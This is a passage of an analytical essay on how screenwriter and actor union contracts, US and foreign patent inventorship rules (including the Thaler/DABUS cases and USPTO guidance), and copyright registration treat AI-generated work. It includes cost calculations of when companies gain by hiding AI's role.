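Paragraph C covers only AI text that nobody has "previously published or exploited". A studio could therefore put an AI story online and then hire a writer to adapt it, as if it were a novel. The writer's minimum would drop by $23,077, and the writer might also lose the story credit and separated rights. The companies promised not to publish AI text in order to evade the rule, but someone would have to prove that motive. The promise also binds only the companies, so it doesn't seem to apply if an unrelated website publishes an AI novel and a studio buys the film rights. Even so, this gap is smaller than the one Article 72 closed, because a writer who adapts a story still gets a full screenplay fee.

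A company could also hide that AI wrote a draft and pay only for a rewrite, saving $80,747. If it got caught a year later, it would owe the missing fee plus about $14,500 in interest, at the contract's late-payment rate of 1.5% a month. If that were the whole penalty, hiding the AI draft would save money on average unless the chance of getting caught was above about 85%. An arbitrator might award more, and a studio that cheated would have trouble hiring good writers. It would also have to explain who wrote the draft. Before credits become final, the company must send its proposed credits to the guild and to every writer who took part, and they might soon discover an invented author.

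A company's duty to disclose is less clear when it gives a writer something short of a draft. The guild's guide for members, *Writers and Artificial Intelligence*, says that employers must disclose AI-generated notes. Paragraph C is narrower, since it mentions written material that the writer has to use as the basis for a script. An executive who reads an AI outline and then describes the plot in a meeting hasn't given the writer any written material.

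The most serious gap in Article 72 is that it doesn't stop a studio from filming an AI script that no writer has touched. In its summary of the 2023 deal, the WGA tells members that AI "can't write or rewrite literary material", which sounds like a ban, but paragraph B only defines AI text as something other than literary material, and paragraph C applies only once a company gives the text to a writer.

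Article 72 may even encourage studios to use AI scripts without hiring a writer. Suppose an AI script needs only a polish. Without Article 72, the studio would pay a writer $23,077 to do it. Under the guild's reading, that writer counts as the first writer, so the studio owes $126,899 for the same work. It can avoid that fee by skipping the polish. This hardly mattered when AI drafts needed heavy rewriting, because a studio had to hire someone anyway. As the drafts improve, a studio's choice is increasingly between paying one writer in full and hiring nobody. A studio that hires nobody takes a greater risk with its copyright and loses the person most likely to notice problems in the script. Television has some extra protection, since on many series the company must keep the lead writer and at least two others employed during production.

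Companies that haven't signed the WGA's contract owe none of these fees. The guild negotiates animation separately and has special agreements for podcasts and video games, so the Article 72 terms don't automatically apply to that work.

Writers have their own reasons to hide their use of AI. A writer on a flat fee earns the same whether a script takes three weeks or three months. Getting the studio's consent to use AI doesn't reduce the writer's minimum fee or credit, so the contract removes much of the disclosure penalty that workers faced in the experiments. But the studio may refuse, or think less of the writer for asking. If studios usually refuse, only writers willing to hide their use of AI will use it. A studio can't easily tell from a finished script whether AI wrote part of it, so it may believe its copyright is stronger than it is.

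There is little public evidence on how often any of this happens. The guild's AI page, updated on November 13, 2026, lists court briefs, letters and policy submissions, but no arbitration under Article 72. The page might leave arbitrations out because it lists policy work, and the meetings under paragraph G can be confidential. The guild asks members to report if a company gives them AI material or asks them to use AI, so it may know much more than it has published.

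### What the 2026 contract added

The 2026 contract runs until May 2030 and keeps all of Article 72. Its main addition requires a company to notify the guild in writing if it is paid to license scripts to an outside firm that will train a commercial, public-facing AI system on them. The guild can then ask for a meeting to discuss the licence, including any money for writers.

This gives the guild information but no right to a share of the fee. The duty also doesn't cover a studio that trains its own model or licenses scripts to an affiliated company. The information is still useful because paragraph F lets the guild and some writers argue that training on their scripts requires their permission, and that argument is hard to pursue without knowing which scripts a studio has licensed.

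Two other changes matter for AI, though neither mentions it. The guaranteed rewrite now covers writers paid up to 225% of the minimum, up from 200%, which makes it a little more valuable to be the first writer. And when nobody has a story credit on a television episode, the credited scriptwriter will now get the whole of any fixed residual, according to the WGA's summary of the contract. Previously the writer got only the script portion, so a company paid less when no person had a story credit.

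### Performers who earn nothing

A synthetic performer is an AI-generated character that is not a replica of a particular actor. Producers pay no wages or residuals for using one, and they make no pension or health contributions unless a special rule requires them.

Lost contributions to a union's health fund also hurt members who still have work. The writers' fund is already losing contributions for other reasons, including a shortage of jobs. By the WGA's estimate, a writer must earn nearly $190,000 a year for contributions to cover the average cost of care, and many who qualify for coverage earn less. A union whose members lose parts to AI characters would have to cover similar costs with contributions from fewer paychecks.

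Under the actors' 2023 contract, a producer who wanted to use a synthetic performer had to notify SAG-AFTRA and bargain over "appropriate consideration". The contract didn't set an amount, and the union's bulletin *Artificial Intelligence (A.I.) Synthetic Performer vs Digital Replica* explained that "consideration" can mean more than money.

For the 2026 talks, the union considered a levy known as the "Tilly tax", after the AI actress Tilly Norwood. *Actors union is bargaining for 'Tilly tax' on AI film characters* (Swezey, 2026) describes it as a fee that would make a synthetic performer cost as much as a real actor. The producer would pay the fee into a fund because there would be no actor to receive it. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, told a labor meeting, "We've got to make sure the economic incentives drive work for humans."

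Advertisers had already accepted a version of this. The 2025 commercials contract prohibits producers from using a synthetic performer mainly to save money, according to SAG-AFTRA's summary (2025). A producer who does so anyway must pay the union's benefit plans what a human would have earned in the role. If the use is permitted and at least one human performer appears on camera in the same commercial, the producer owes the plans 1.5 session fees (a session fee is the basic payment for a day's work), the usual contributions on that sum and, where they apply, the minimum fees for holding and airing the commercial.

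At union minimums, a synthetic performer therefore costs half a session fee more than a person would. But when the cast is entirely synthetic, the contract sets no price, and the producer and the union must bargain over the contribution. *2025 SAG-AFTRA Commercials Contracts MOAs transform in the digital age* (2025), by DLA Piper, the law firm that led the talks for the advertising side, describes the amount as subject to bargaining, "if any". An advertiser that hires one real actor will pay for each AI character in the cast, while one that hires nobody might negotiate the contribution down to nothing. As with the AI script that needs a polish, the rule can make it cheaper to use no people at all.

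### What the actors agreed instead

The film and television studios rejected the levy. Two studio sources cited in TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections* said it was a nonstarter because the studios' use of synthetic performers was still hypothetical. The studios generally resist contract terms on technology they haven't yet used.

Members ratified a different arrangement with 91.4% of the vote, Screen Daily reports. The union's summary, as it appears in the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026), contains these terms:

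- Producers accept a principle "strongly favoring human performances".
- They declare that they don't intend to use a synthetic performer in a human role that a person would otherwise play, unless it brings "significant additional value" to the film.
- They must follow a strict schedule for notifying the union and bargaining with it.
- If they break any of these commitments, the union can go to arbitration and seek damages, which may exceed what a human actor would have earned.

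The contract doesn't define "significant additional value", according to TheWrap, but producers must also show that the synthetic performer adds value compared with a digital replica, an AI copy of a real actor. A producer who says a stunt is too dangerous for a person would have to explain why a replica couldn't do it. Crabtree-Ireland sees very little difference in what the two can do, so this requirement could rule out most justifications.

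Unlike a synthetic performer, a replica earns money for a particular person. The 2026 contract sets the day performer's rate as the minimum for using a replica that the producer didn't create, and adds residuals if a human in the same part would have received them. This is the closest the actors came to Article 72, because a person still gets paid as if they had done the part of the work that AI did. With a synthetic performer, there is no such person to pay, which may be why the actors couldn't simply copy the writers' rule.

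### A fixed price or a test of value

To compare the levy with the test, suppose an actor would cost $100,000 in pay and contributions, plus $30,000 for travel, costumes and time on set. A synthetic performer would cost $15,000 to generate, and the audience would like both equally. Without any rule, the studio would save $115,000 by using AI.

A levy of $100,000 cuts that saving to $15,000, but the studio still picks the synthetic performer. The two would cost the same only if the levy matched everything the studio saves, including the time on set. A levy based on the union's minimum pay would fall even further short if the part would otherwise have gone to a well-paid actor.

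Under the test, the studio has no good case, since the synthetic performer adds nothing except savings. If it goes ahead anyway and an arbitrator awards only the actor's $100,000, it still comes out ahead by $15,000. If the award would be $300,000, going ahead loses money on average once the chance of losing the arbitration exceeds about 38%. The possibility of damages above an actor's pay is therefore essential to the actors' deal, because without it a studio would owe at most that pay, and only if it lost.

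The levy is predictable, so producers can budget for it, and the benefit funds get money each time without having to prove anything. It also lets a director use a synthetic performer for a good artistic reason at a known price. Its drawback is that it lets studios pay to replace actors. The actor who would have had the part gets nothing directly, and the funds become partly dependent on income from the technology that is displacing their members.

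The test aims to keep roles for human performers. Crabtree-Ireland expects bargaining and arbitration to take about a month, which is expensive for a production that has already booked stages and locations. He also argues that uncertainty deters companies, because an arbitrator might disagree with them about value. According to RedShark News, the union's leaders think these terms will confine synthetic performers to a few edge cases.

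The same uncertainty could work against the union, though. A studio that wants to save money has an incentive to describe its choice as artistic, and arbitrators have no agreed definition to check that claim against. A few early rulings in the studios' favor could make the test easy to pass until the contract expires in June 2030. The union also has to watch for violations and pay to pursue them. It will probably notice a synthetic lead actor but might miss a few synthetic extras in a crowd scene.

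A character counts as a synthetic performer only if it gives the clear impression of being a real person and no human provides its voice. If a producer hires an actor to voice an AI-generated body, the character seems to fall outside the definition, even though nobody is paid for the on-screen performance.

A levy high enough to cover all of the studio's savings would probably create better incentives than an undefined test. But the union couldn't get even a lower levy, and the test gives the union some power over cases that the 2023 contract left almost entirely to bargaining. The two could also be combined, as they already are in the commercials contract, which bans using synthetic performers mainly to save money and sets a fixed charge for many of the uses it allows.

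## Patents: naming a human inventor for AI-assisted work

Under the screenwriters' contract, an AI system isn't a writer, so the person who reworks its draft gets paid as the first writer. US patent law doesn't accept AI as an inventor either, but the result can be much worse for the company that used it, because nobody can hold a valid patent on something no person invented. A patent lets its owner stop others from making, using or selling an invention, usually until 20 years after the application, which can be worth billions for a successful drug.

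### Why a patent needs the right inventor

A US patent belongs first to its inventors, even if they made the invention at work. Their employer owns it only if they sign over their rights, usually in an employment contract. If two people invent something together and have no agreement, both own the patent and each can use it without the other's permission. Each inventor must also sign an oath or declaration that they believe they are an original inventor of something the patent covers. These rules are the same when inventors use AI, according to the US Patent and Trademark Office's *Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2024). An AI system has no rights to sign over, and nobody should file an oath on its behalf.

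An honest mistake in the list of inventors doesn't invalidate a patent if the owner can correct it. But in April 2026 the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for US patent cases, held that a patent is invalid if it names the wrong inventors and nobody can fix the error. The case didn't involve AI. Bloomberg Law's *Inventorship Issue Dooms Railing Patents at Federal Circuit* (2026) reports that Fortress Iron, which sells fences and railings, had left a Chinese inventor off its patent applications. It couldn't find him to give him the legally required notice before a correction, so it lost two patents.

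Fortress Iron found the man after the ruling and asked the court to reconsider. Its *Petition for Panel Rehearing and Rehearing En Banc* (2026) argues that any co-inventor could now destroy a patent by objecting to being named on it. Someone who had signed away all their rights and joined a competitor would have a good reason to object.

If an applicant deliberately lied to the USPTO about who the inventors were, a court can also find inequitable conduct and refuse to enforce the patent at all.

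The test of inventorship is conception, which courts define as forming a "definite and permanent idea of the complete and operative invention". The idea must be clear enough that someone with ordinary skill in the field could carry it out without extensive research. A goal or a research plan isn't enough, but inventors don't have to know that their idea will work. The patent lawyers Jorge Goldstein and David Holman give the example of the HIV drug AZT in *AI Is Inventing Molecules* (IDEA law review, 2026). The people who thought of using AZT against HIV were the inventors of that use, while the government scientists who later confirmed its antiviral activity were not.

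### Thaler's test case

Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, applied for patents on two inventions, including a food container, and named an AI system called DABUS (Device for the Autonomous Bootstrapping of Unified Sentience) as the only inventor. He said DABUS had produced them on its own. The USPTO replied that he had failed to identify an inventor (Foley & Lardner, 2022), and it denied his petition to reconsider.

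Thaler lost in a district court in 2021 and at the Federal Circuit in 2022, in *Thaler v. Vidal*. The Patent Act defines an inventor as an "individual", and the judges held that this word means a human being unless Congress indicates otherwise. They left open whether people can patent inventions they make with AI's help. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case (Brittain, *US Supreme Court rejects computer scientist’s lawsuit over AI-generated inventions*). Thaler also lost a parallel copyright case, according to Holland & Knight (2026).

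He filed applications in many other places, with these results:

| Place | Latest ruling | Result |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Supreme Court declined the case, April 2023 | Only a human can be an inventor |
| European Patent Office | Board of Appeal, December 2021 | Only a human can be an inventor |
| Australia | High Court refused an appeal, November 2022 | Thaler's early win, in 2021, no longer stands |
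| United Kingdom | Supreme Court, December 2023 | Only a human can be an inventor, and owning the AI gives no right to a patent |
| Germany | Federal Court of Justice, June 2024 | The applicant must name a human but may add that AI helped |
| Japan | Supreme Court dismissed the appeal, March 2026 | Only inventions with a human inventor qualify |
| South Africa | Patent office, July 2021 | Granted a patent naming DABUS, without a full examination |

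The most recent of these is the Japanese decision, reported by SOFTIC, a Japanese software information centre. Thaler also argued there that he owned DABUS's inventions as the owner of a tree owns its fruit. The Intellectual Property High Court rejected this because the relevant rules cover tangible things and DABUS isn't one, according to AIPPI's *AI as an Inventor of Patents?* The court left the legislature to decide whether to protect AI inventions.

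None of these courts had to decide whether DABUS invented anything. They accepted Thaler's claim that it had, and he lost because of that claim. In Britain, one appeal judge thought Thaler had met the legal requirement by honestly saying who he believed the inventor was, according to Managing IP's *AI can’t invent, UK Supreme Court rules*. The Supreme Court disagreed, but said the outcome might have been different if Thaler had claimed to be the inventor and described DABUS as a sophisticated tool. *No take-backs for Thaler on AI inventorship claim* (Bosse, 2025) reports that he could not later take back his original claim that DABUS was the inventor. The lesson for future applicants is to name a person from the start.

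### Two sets of US guidance

The USPTO's 2024 guidance tried to make sure that the named person had really contributed. It borrowed a test from *Pannu v. Iolab* (1998), a case about joint inventors. Under the Pannu factors, each inventor must:

- contribute significantly to conceiving the invention or, in some cases, to making it work
- make a contribution that is "not insignificant in quality" compared with the whole invention
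- do more than explain well-known ideas to the real inventors.

Courts had used these factors to decide which of several people were inventors. The USPTO applied them even when one person had worked alone with an AI system. It applied them separately to each claim, meaning each numbered sentence that defines something the patent covers. If no person had contributed significantly to a claim, the applicant had to cancel or amend it.

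In November 2025, the USPTO withdrew all of its earlier guidance on AI-assisted inventions. Its *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025) compares AI systems to laboratory equipment, software and research databases. Since an AI can't be a joint inventor, the Pannu factors for joint inventorship don't apply to one person using AI, and the only question is whether that person conceived the invention. The factors still apply when more than one person is involved. The USPTO's short notice, *Revised inventorship guidance for AI-assisted inventions* (2025), links the change to an executive order that directed agencies to revise the previous administration's AI policies.

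Patent lawyers disagree about how much the USPTO's November 2025 guidance changed. Rich and Borella (2025) point out that the old and new guidance rely on the same court decisions, and compare the change to sports officials being told to watch for different things. Garg and Chagoya Cortés (2026), in *USPTO Issues New Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions (November 2025)*, call it a significant policy shift. Lanza (2025), in *USPTO Issues Superseding Guidance On Inventorship For AI-Assisted Inventions*, expects the new guidance to make human inventorship easier to establish.

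Lanza is probably right about what happens at the USPTO, but the new guidance as written is stricter in one respect. It requires a person working alone with AI to have a complete idea of the invention, whereas under the 2024 guidance a person who contributed half of an idea could be the inventor even if an AI supplied the other half. Neither document binds the courts, so a patent that is easier to get under the 2025 guidance isn't necessarily safer in a lawsuit.

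### The chemist and the fifty molecules

Suppose a chemist asks a general-purpose model for molecules that bind to a particular protein. The model suggests fifty. She picks one, makes it and confirms in the laboratory that it binds. Her employer wants a patent on the molecule itself.

She has a weak case for being named as an inventor under the 2024 guidance. Her request only gave the model a problem to solve, although a carefully constructed prompt might have counted towards inventorship. Recognising a good suggestion doesn't necessarily make her an inventor, especially if any skilled chemist would have seen its value. Making and testing the molecule isn't enough alone. Her best argument is an exception for unpredictable fields such as chemistry, where courts sometimes accept that an inventor completes the idea only through a successful experiment.

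The 2025 guidance is harder to apply. By the time she files, the chemist knows the molecule's whole structure and can describe it precisely. She is the inventor if conception only requires having the complete idea in mind, but not if it means coming up with the idea, because the structure came from the model. The USPTO accepts that AI tools can "generate ideas", which favors the chemist, but it also requires a human to have conceived the invention.

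Two older cases described by Goldstein and Holman show that a court would have to decide whether the model's list counts as conception of the molecule. In *MacMillan v. Moffett*, MacMillan was the first to confirm by testing that a certain structure was active, but Moffett had already thought of that structure and remained the inventor. In *Bergendahl v. Sasai*, nobody had previously conceived an active compound, so the researcher who identified the active structure among several was the inventor. The chemist resembles that researcher if only people can conceive things, because then nobody conceived the molecule before her. She is in MacMillan's position if a court treats the model's list like a list from a colleague.

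In that case there is no other inventor to name. The model's developers weren't working on this protein and had never heard of the molecule, so nobody could get a valid patent on it.

Small changes to the facts matter a lot:

| What the chemist did | 2024 guidance | 2025 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Tested the model's top suggestion | Probably not an inventor | Unclear, but the USPTO would presume she is |
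| Specified a binding site and detailed design limits first | Possibly an inventor | Stronger case, but still unclear |
| Changed the molecule's structure after testing it | Inventor of the changed molecule | Probably inventor of the changed molecule |
| Built a model for this problem, then tested its output | Probably an inventor | Unclear, because she didn't know the structure until the model produced it |

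The two 2024 answers at the bottom of the table come from the USPTO's *Example 2*, about a fictional prostate cancer drug. In the first scenario, a model scores about 20,000 compounds on how well they should bind to a mutated protein. Marisa, a professor, picks the top six, and her colleague Naz makes them. The best one also binds to the healthy protein, which could cause side effects, so Marisa and Naz redesign it. They are the inventors of the redesigned drug. The data scientist who ran the model and the one who trained and maintained it for general use are not. In the second scenario, Marisa and the data scientist build a new model for this problem, and they count as inventors of a molecule it produces even though they don't alter it. The USPTO didn't consider an unaltered molecule from a general-purpose model, which is the chemist's situation and probably a common one.

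Real projects can be further from traditional inventing than the chemist's. Goldstein and Holman describe a 2025 project in which AI generated nearly 30 million candidate antibiotics. The AI filtered these and, either alone or with the researchers, selected 22 to make and test. One was potent against *Staphylococcus aureus*. The researchers had chosen the problem and the criteria but didn't know that compound's structure until the AI produced it. Goldstein and Holman don't say who its legal inventors are, because they don't have all the facts.

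### What companies gain by overstating the human part

Naming the chemist can be honest when the law is this unclear. But if her employer privately believes that the AI invented the molecule, the earlier formula for concealment applies. Suppose the patent is worth R = 100 and honesty would earn the company nothing, so D = 0. If caught, the company would lose the patent and a further F = 20 through legal fees and damage to its other patents. Overstating the chemist's part then pays unless the chance of being caught is above 100/120, or 83%, compared with 10% for the worker in the earlier example.

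The company may have better honest options, such as keeping the invention secret. If it could do that and earn 30, the threshold would fall to 58%. Secrecy doesn't require naming an inventor, and it suits inventions such as an enzyme that a manufacturer uses only inside its own factory. Goldstein and Holman predict that companies will keep more AI inventions secret, which would deprive other researchers of the technical details that patents publish. They don't offer evidence that this has started, and they acknowledge that secrecy is often impractical for drugs because regulators require disclosure. Secrecy also doesn't protect against a rival who makes the same discovery independently, which seems more likely when the rival can put the same question to a similar model.

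Another option is to add a real human contribution. In *When AI drives discovery*, Kim (2026) advises drug companies to have researchers alter an AI-generated molecule, for instance to make it last longer in the body or easier to manufacture. The altered molecule can qualify as new and non-obvious largely because the original was. The people who altered it are then its inventors, even if the change wouldn't have deserved a patent on its own. Companies can also patent human decisions about doses, drug combinations and which patients to treat.

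If these patents were worth 80, the threshold for overstating the chemist's part would drop to 17%. Some of the extra work would also improve the drug, but a company might change a molecule that was already good enough just so it could name a human inventor. Kim accepts that changing the molecule may take more time and doesn't make the original patentable. A trivial change isn't worth much if the original works just as well, because a competitor may be able to sell the original instead.

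The rules require a human inventor, but they can also encourage companies to use AI in place of people who would be entitled to credit. In *Falana v. Kent State University*, a chemist had developed the specific method for making a group of compounds. The Federal Circuit held that this was a significant contribution to conceiving the compounds, so he should have been named as a co-inventor. A company that asks an outside chemist for such a method may therefore have to share its patent, unless the chemist signs the rights over. If an AI supplies the method, the company has nobody to share the patent with. It needs only one human inventor for each claim, and it can choose an employee who has already agreed to transfer any rights.

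### Who looks behind the names

USPTO examiners presume that the people named on an application are the true inventors. They mainly compare the claims with earlier technology, and an application normally contains nothing to show where the idea came from. In 2024, the USPTO told examiners to look carefully at any evidence on inventorship and said they could ask for more. It also reminded applicants that they might have to disclose evidence that an AI had made a named inventor's contribution, although it expected that they would rarely need to submit anything. It suggested that patent lawyers ask clients whether and how they had used AI. The 2025 guidance omits these reminders, but the underlying duty of candor still applies.

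The USPTO doesn't routinely ask whether applicants used AI, so nobody can count how often they did or how often they exaggerated their own contribution.

The first serious check usually comes if someone challenges the patent in court. The challenger can ask for prompts, model outputs and laboratory notes in discovery, the stage of a US lawsuit when each side must hand over relevant documents. Timestamps might show that a structure appeared in the model's output before any person wrote it down, or a detailed prompt might show that the chemist had worked out most of it herself. Crowell & Moring's *Who Invented That?* (2026) advises companies accused of infringement to look for evidence of AI use, and patent owners to record human contributions as they happen.

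Most patents never reach court, so the average chance that a wrongly named inventor will be discovered is low. The chance is much higher for a successful drug, because generic manufacturers have a lot to gain from overturning the patent. Kim describes a hypothetical case in which a challenger attacks the patent years after the drug's approval, when it could still protect the drug for another decade. The company's records show that the AI designed the molecule and the tests, and that the scientists followed its instructions. By then it is too late for the company to involve them more.

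Good records help a court find the truth, but scientists have an incentive to record some things more carefully than others. A scientist who knows that a judge may read the notebook will write down every human insight and may describe the AI's suggestions as "options considered". A company could also stop keeping AI logs, but it would then have less evidence for its own inventors, and destroying records once it expects a lawsuit can lead to sanctions. Investors might demand better records long before a lawsuit. Atamewan (2026), in *Valuing What the Machine Helped Build*, argues that investors should put a price on doubts about who made an AI-assisted invention.

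No US decision yet seems to have struck down a patent because AI conceived the invention. Crowell & Moring and Goldstein and Holman think the Fortress Iron ruling makes such a decision more likely. A missing co-inventor might turn up, as Fortress's did, but nobody can ever add an AI to a patent as an inventor. Leaving out an AI isn't the same mistake, though, because Fortress had left out someone who was legally an inventor, and an AI never is. A challenger would do better to argue that the people named on the patent didn't conceive the invention and that no one else can replace them. The outcome would then depend on the question the chemist's case raises, which the Fortress ruling didn't address.

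### Inventors' pay

In the United States, employment contracts usually determine what inventors get, and many receive only their salary or a small bonus. In Germany, by contrast, employees have a legal right to reasonable pay for an invention that their employer claims, and official guidelines from 1959 explain how to calculate it. The basic formula multiplies the value of the invention by the employee's share.

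The share depends on three scores: who identified the problem, how the employee solved it and what position they hold in the company. The score for solving the problem ranges from 1 to 6, and it is lower when the employee relied on company knowledge or technical aids. A scale converts the total into a percentage. For example, a total of 6 gives 10% and a total of 8 gives 15%.

Suppose a chemist would have scored a total of 8 without AI, including 3 for solving the problem. If the company's AI system counts as a technical aid and did most of the solving, the score for solving could drop to 1 and the total to 6. On an invention worth €1 million, the chemist's pay would fall from €150,000 to €100,000. The drop would be smaller for the many industrial scientists whose scores are already low because they rely heavily on company equipment.

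This is a prediction from the guidelines, and no German ruling so far seems to have cut an inventor's pay because of AI. An employer that asked for such a cut would also put its patent at risk. It would have to show that the AI did most of the work, although the patent depends on the chemist having conceived the invention, and anything it submitted in the pay dispute could help a competitor who wants to invalidate the patent. The chemist faces a risk too, since admitting how much the AI did could reduce both the payment and the chance of having a patent at all.

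### Should applicants name the AI?

Ryan Abbott, the law professor who led Thaler's legal team, argues that the law should let applicants name an AI as the inventor and give the patent to the AI's owner. He worries that people will claim inventions they didn't make, which will devalue the work of real human inventors. His concern isn't fairness to the machine, which doesn't care about credit. He also thinks patents on AI inventions would encourage companies to build inventive systems and publish what those systems discover.

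In the formula, his proposal raises the reward for honesty. If a patent naming an AI were worth 95 and one naming a person 100, overstating the chemist's part would be worthwhile only if the chance of discovery were below about 4%. This is a good argument because it doesn't depend on examiners getting better at detecting false claims.

One objection to Abbott's position is that patents exist to encourage people. The USPTO made this argument in 2024, warning against "locking up innovation created without human ingenuity". If patents didn't require a human inventor, a company with enough computing power could claim huge numbers of molecules that no person had thought about. Abbott can reply that people still decide whether to build, run and pay for these systems, and that inventions that are obvious or have no known use would still be unpatentable. But those tests might not limit the number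 of patents much if AI makes non-obvious inventions easy to produce.

His proposal could also create the reverse problem. Companies now have a reason to exaggerate their employees' contributions, because a patent needs a human inventor. If they could get an equally good patent by naming the AI, they would have a reason to play down those contributions, especially in Germany, where that could save them from having to pay the inventor. A chemist who had contributed a real idea would have to prove it against an employer that controls the logs.

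Goldstein and Holman would go further and let the owner of an invention apply without naming any inventors or filing an oath. That would remove the main reason to make false claims about people and protect patents from disputes like Fortress Iron's. But employees would lose the public record of what they invented, which helps them find their next job. They could also lose bargaining power if companies no longer needed their signatures.

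The German approach is more modest. Applicants must still name a person as the inventor, but they can mention the AI's part in the application without automatically losing the patent. This doesn't help when no person did enough to count as an inventor, but in the many cases where an employee did, the applicant can be honest about the AI while the employee keeps the credit and a claim to be paid.

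## Copyright: registering AI-assisted work and rewriting open-source code

Copyright is much easier to get than a patent. It begins as soon as someone writes down or records an original work, with no fee or examination. But American authors must register a work with the US Copyright Office before they can sue anyone for copying it, and must state on the application who created what. One human inventor can secure a patent claim on an entire molecule, but copyright covers only the parts of a work that a person created, so a publisher can own the copyright to only half of an AI-assisted book.

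### Thaler's picture

Stephen Thaler, who named his DABUS system as an inventor, ran a similar test with a picture called "A Recent Entrance to Paradise". According to Sterne Kessler's *Cert Denied but One Thing Is Cert-ain*, Thaler wrote on the copyright application that the work was "Created autonomously by machine". He listed his Creativity Machine as the only author and himself as the owner.

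The Copyright Office refused to register Thaler's work, and in March 2025 the federal appeals court in Washington agreed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*. The judges held that copyright law requires a work to be "authored in the first instance by a human being", as quoted in Morgan Lewis' *Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted Works* (2026). The Copyright Act doesn't define "author", so the judges inferred the meaning from its other provisions. Copyright usually lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, it can pass to a surviving spouse and children, and an owner must sign a document to transfer it. None of this makes sense for a machine. Thaler pointed out that a company can be the legal author of what its employees make. The judges replied that the Act only treats the employer as if it were the author, so this rule doesn't make a machine an author.

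Thaler also argued that he was the author because he had built and used the machine. Knobbe Martens' *Thaler v. Perlmutter* explains that he had waived this argument by naming the machine as the author on the form. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on March 2, 2026, but it could consider the human authorship requirement in another case.

### How much a person has to contribute

The ruling covers only works with no human author. In a January 2025 report on copyrightability, the Copyright Office considered works made partly by humans and partly by AI, and concluded that authors don't lose their copyright by using AI as an aid. When AI generates the content, a person owns the copyright in anything they wrote or drew that is still visible in the output, any creative changes they make afterwards, and any creative arrangement they make of the pieces.

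With current technology, prompts alone aren't enough to give a user copyright in an AI system's output, because the system fills in most of the details and the same prompt can give very different results. Choosing the best of many outputs isn't enough either. The US Copyright Office rejected a comparison between prompting and Jackson Pollock's drip paintings, which also depended on chance, because Pollock still chose the colours, the number of layers and where each addition went.

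Jason Allen is challenging this view in *Allen v. Perlmutter*. His image "Théâtre D'opéra Spatial" won a prize at the Colorado State Fair in 2022. He says he entered at least 624 prompts into the image generator Midjourney before editing the result in Photoshop. The Office was willing to register his edits if he gave up any claim to what Midjourney had generated, but he refused and sued.

In August 2025, Allen asked the court to rule without a trial, according to the Artificial Inventor Project's *Allen v Perlmutter*. He compares Midjourney to a camera. The Copyright Office replied in January 2026 that he is claiming expression that Midjourney created. Law360's case page, *Allen v. Perlmutter*, listed no decision as of June 2026.

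Photographers don't control everything in a picture either, and American courts have protected photographs since the 1880s. Allen's argument seems strong for someone who makes hundreds of revisions to match a picture they already have in mind, but it is weak for someone who types one line and likes the result. The Office treats both the same way, which makes its rule easy to apply. But the rule also gives an artist who wants copyright a reason to edit the image in Photoshop rather than write more prompts, even if more prompts would give a better picture.

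### What one registration covers

Kris Kashtanova registered a comic book, *Zarya of the Dawn*, in September 2022 without telling the U.S. Copyright Office that Midjourney had made the images. The Office found out from Kashtanova's social media posts. In February 2023 it cancelled the registration and issued a narrower one.

| Part of the comic | Protected? | What a rival may do |
|---|---|---|
| The text | Yes | Tell a similar story in different words |
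| The selection and arrangement of text and images | Yes | Use the same images in a different layout |
| Each Midjourney image | No | Print it on a T-shirt and sell it |
| Slight retouching of Zarya's lips | No, too minor | Copy the retouched image |

Kashtanova can stop someone from selling copies of the whole comic, which is probably the most valuable right. But a toy company or poster shop would want the pictures, and it can use those without paying her.

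### Why applicants understate AI's part

In March 2023 the US Copyright Office told applicants to disclose any AI-generated content that is more than trivial. They must describe what the human author created and exclude the AI-generated part from the claim. Those who had already registered a work without this disclosure had to correct the record.

Anyone who knowingly makes a false statement about an important fact on the application faces a fine of up to $2,500, though prosecutions are very rare. A court can also disregard a registration if the applicant knew a statement was wrong and the Office would have refused registration if it had known too. The Supreme Court decided in 2022 that an honest mistake about the law is not grounds for disregarding a registration. An applicant who didn't know the rule on AI is therefore safer than one who ignored a lawyer's advice about it, although courts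 can treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge.

Suppose a publisher values a registration covering a whole illustrated book at $10,000, and an honest one covering only the text and layout at $7,000. If it would lose the registration and pay the full $2,500 fine when caught, the formula for concealment shows that hiding the AI is worth more than disclosing it when the chance of discovery is below 3,000/12,500, or 24%. But Kashtanova, whom nobody accused of lying, kept a registration for everything except the images, just as she would have with a fully honest application. If the publisher can expect the same treatment, it risks only the fine and the extra $3,000, and the threshold rises to 3,000/5,500, or about 55%.

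The real chance of discovery is probably far lower. The Office generally accepts what applicants say unless something in the file contradicts it. It learned about *Zarya* from social media, and about Allen's image because the prize made national news. Both artists had talked openly about using AI, so someone who says nothing in public is much less likely to be discovered.

Honest applicants can also have trouble identifying what the AI contributed. Mukherjee and Chang think the human and AI contributions are easy to separate when someone uses an image generator, because the person writes prompts and picks an image while the system draws. Separating them is much harder with an AI research agent that chooses and weighs sources and decides how to structure a report. A writer who works that material into a longer text may not know which parts to exclude from the copyright claim, and has a financial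 reason to claim the parts they are unsure about.

### Keeping a person in the process

A company that needs to own the copyright in its work has good reason to keep a person involved, because the copyright could be worth more than the pay saved by leaving the work to AI. The law firm Knobbe Martens advises clients to document meaningful human contributions thoroughly.

But a game studio that lets AI design its main character could hire an artist to spend ten minutes adjusting the character's collar, just so that the registration form can name a human author. In *What Makes Creation Human?*, Cao (2026) offers a way to tell this apart from real creative work. Cao argues that authorship depends on whether the person's reasons shape the work as it develops, and whether they could reject the direction the AI suggests and take another. Writing many prompts or having the power to pick the final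 version doesn't make someone an author. Adjusting the collar therefore fails the test, but an artist would pass it by deciding that the character looks too heroic for the story and redrawing her with a limp and a borrowed coat.

Copyright gives companies a better incentive than patent law does to involve people in the work, because it protects only what a human artist adds. If an artist changed only the shape of an AI-generated character's collar, the studio would own that shape, and a rival could copy the rest of the character. To protect the parts that customers will pay for, the studio needs an artist to make them.

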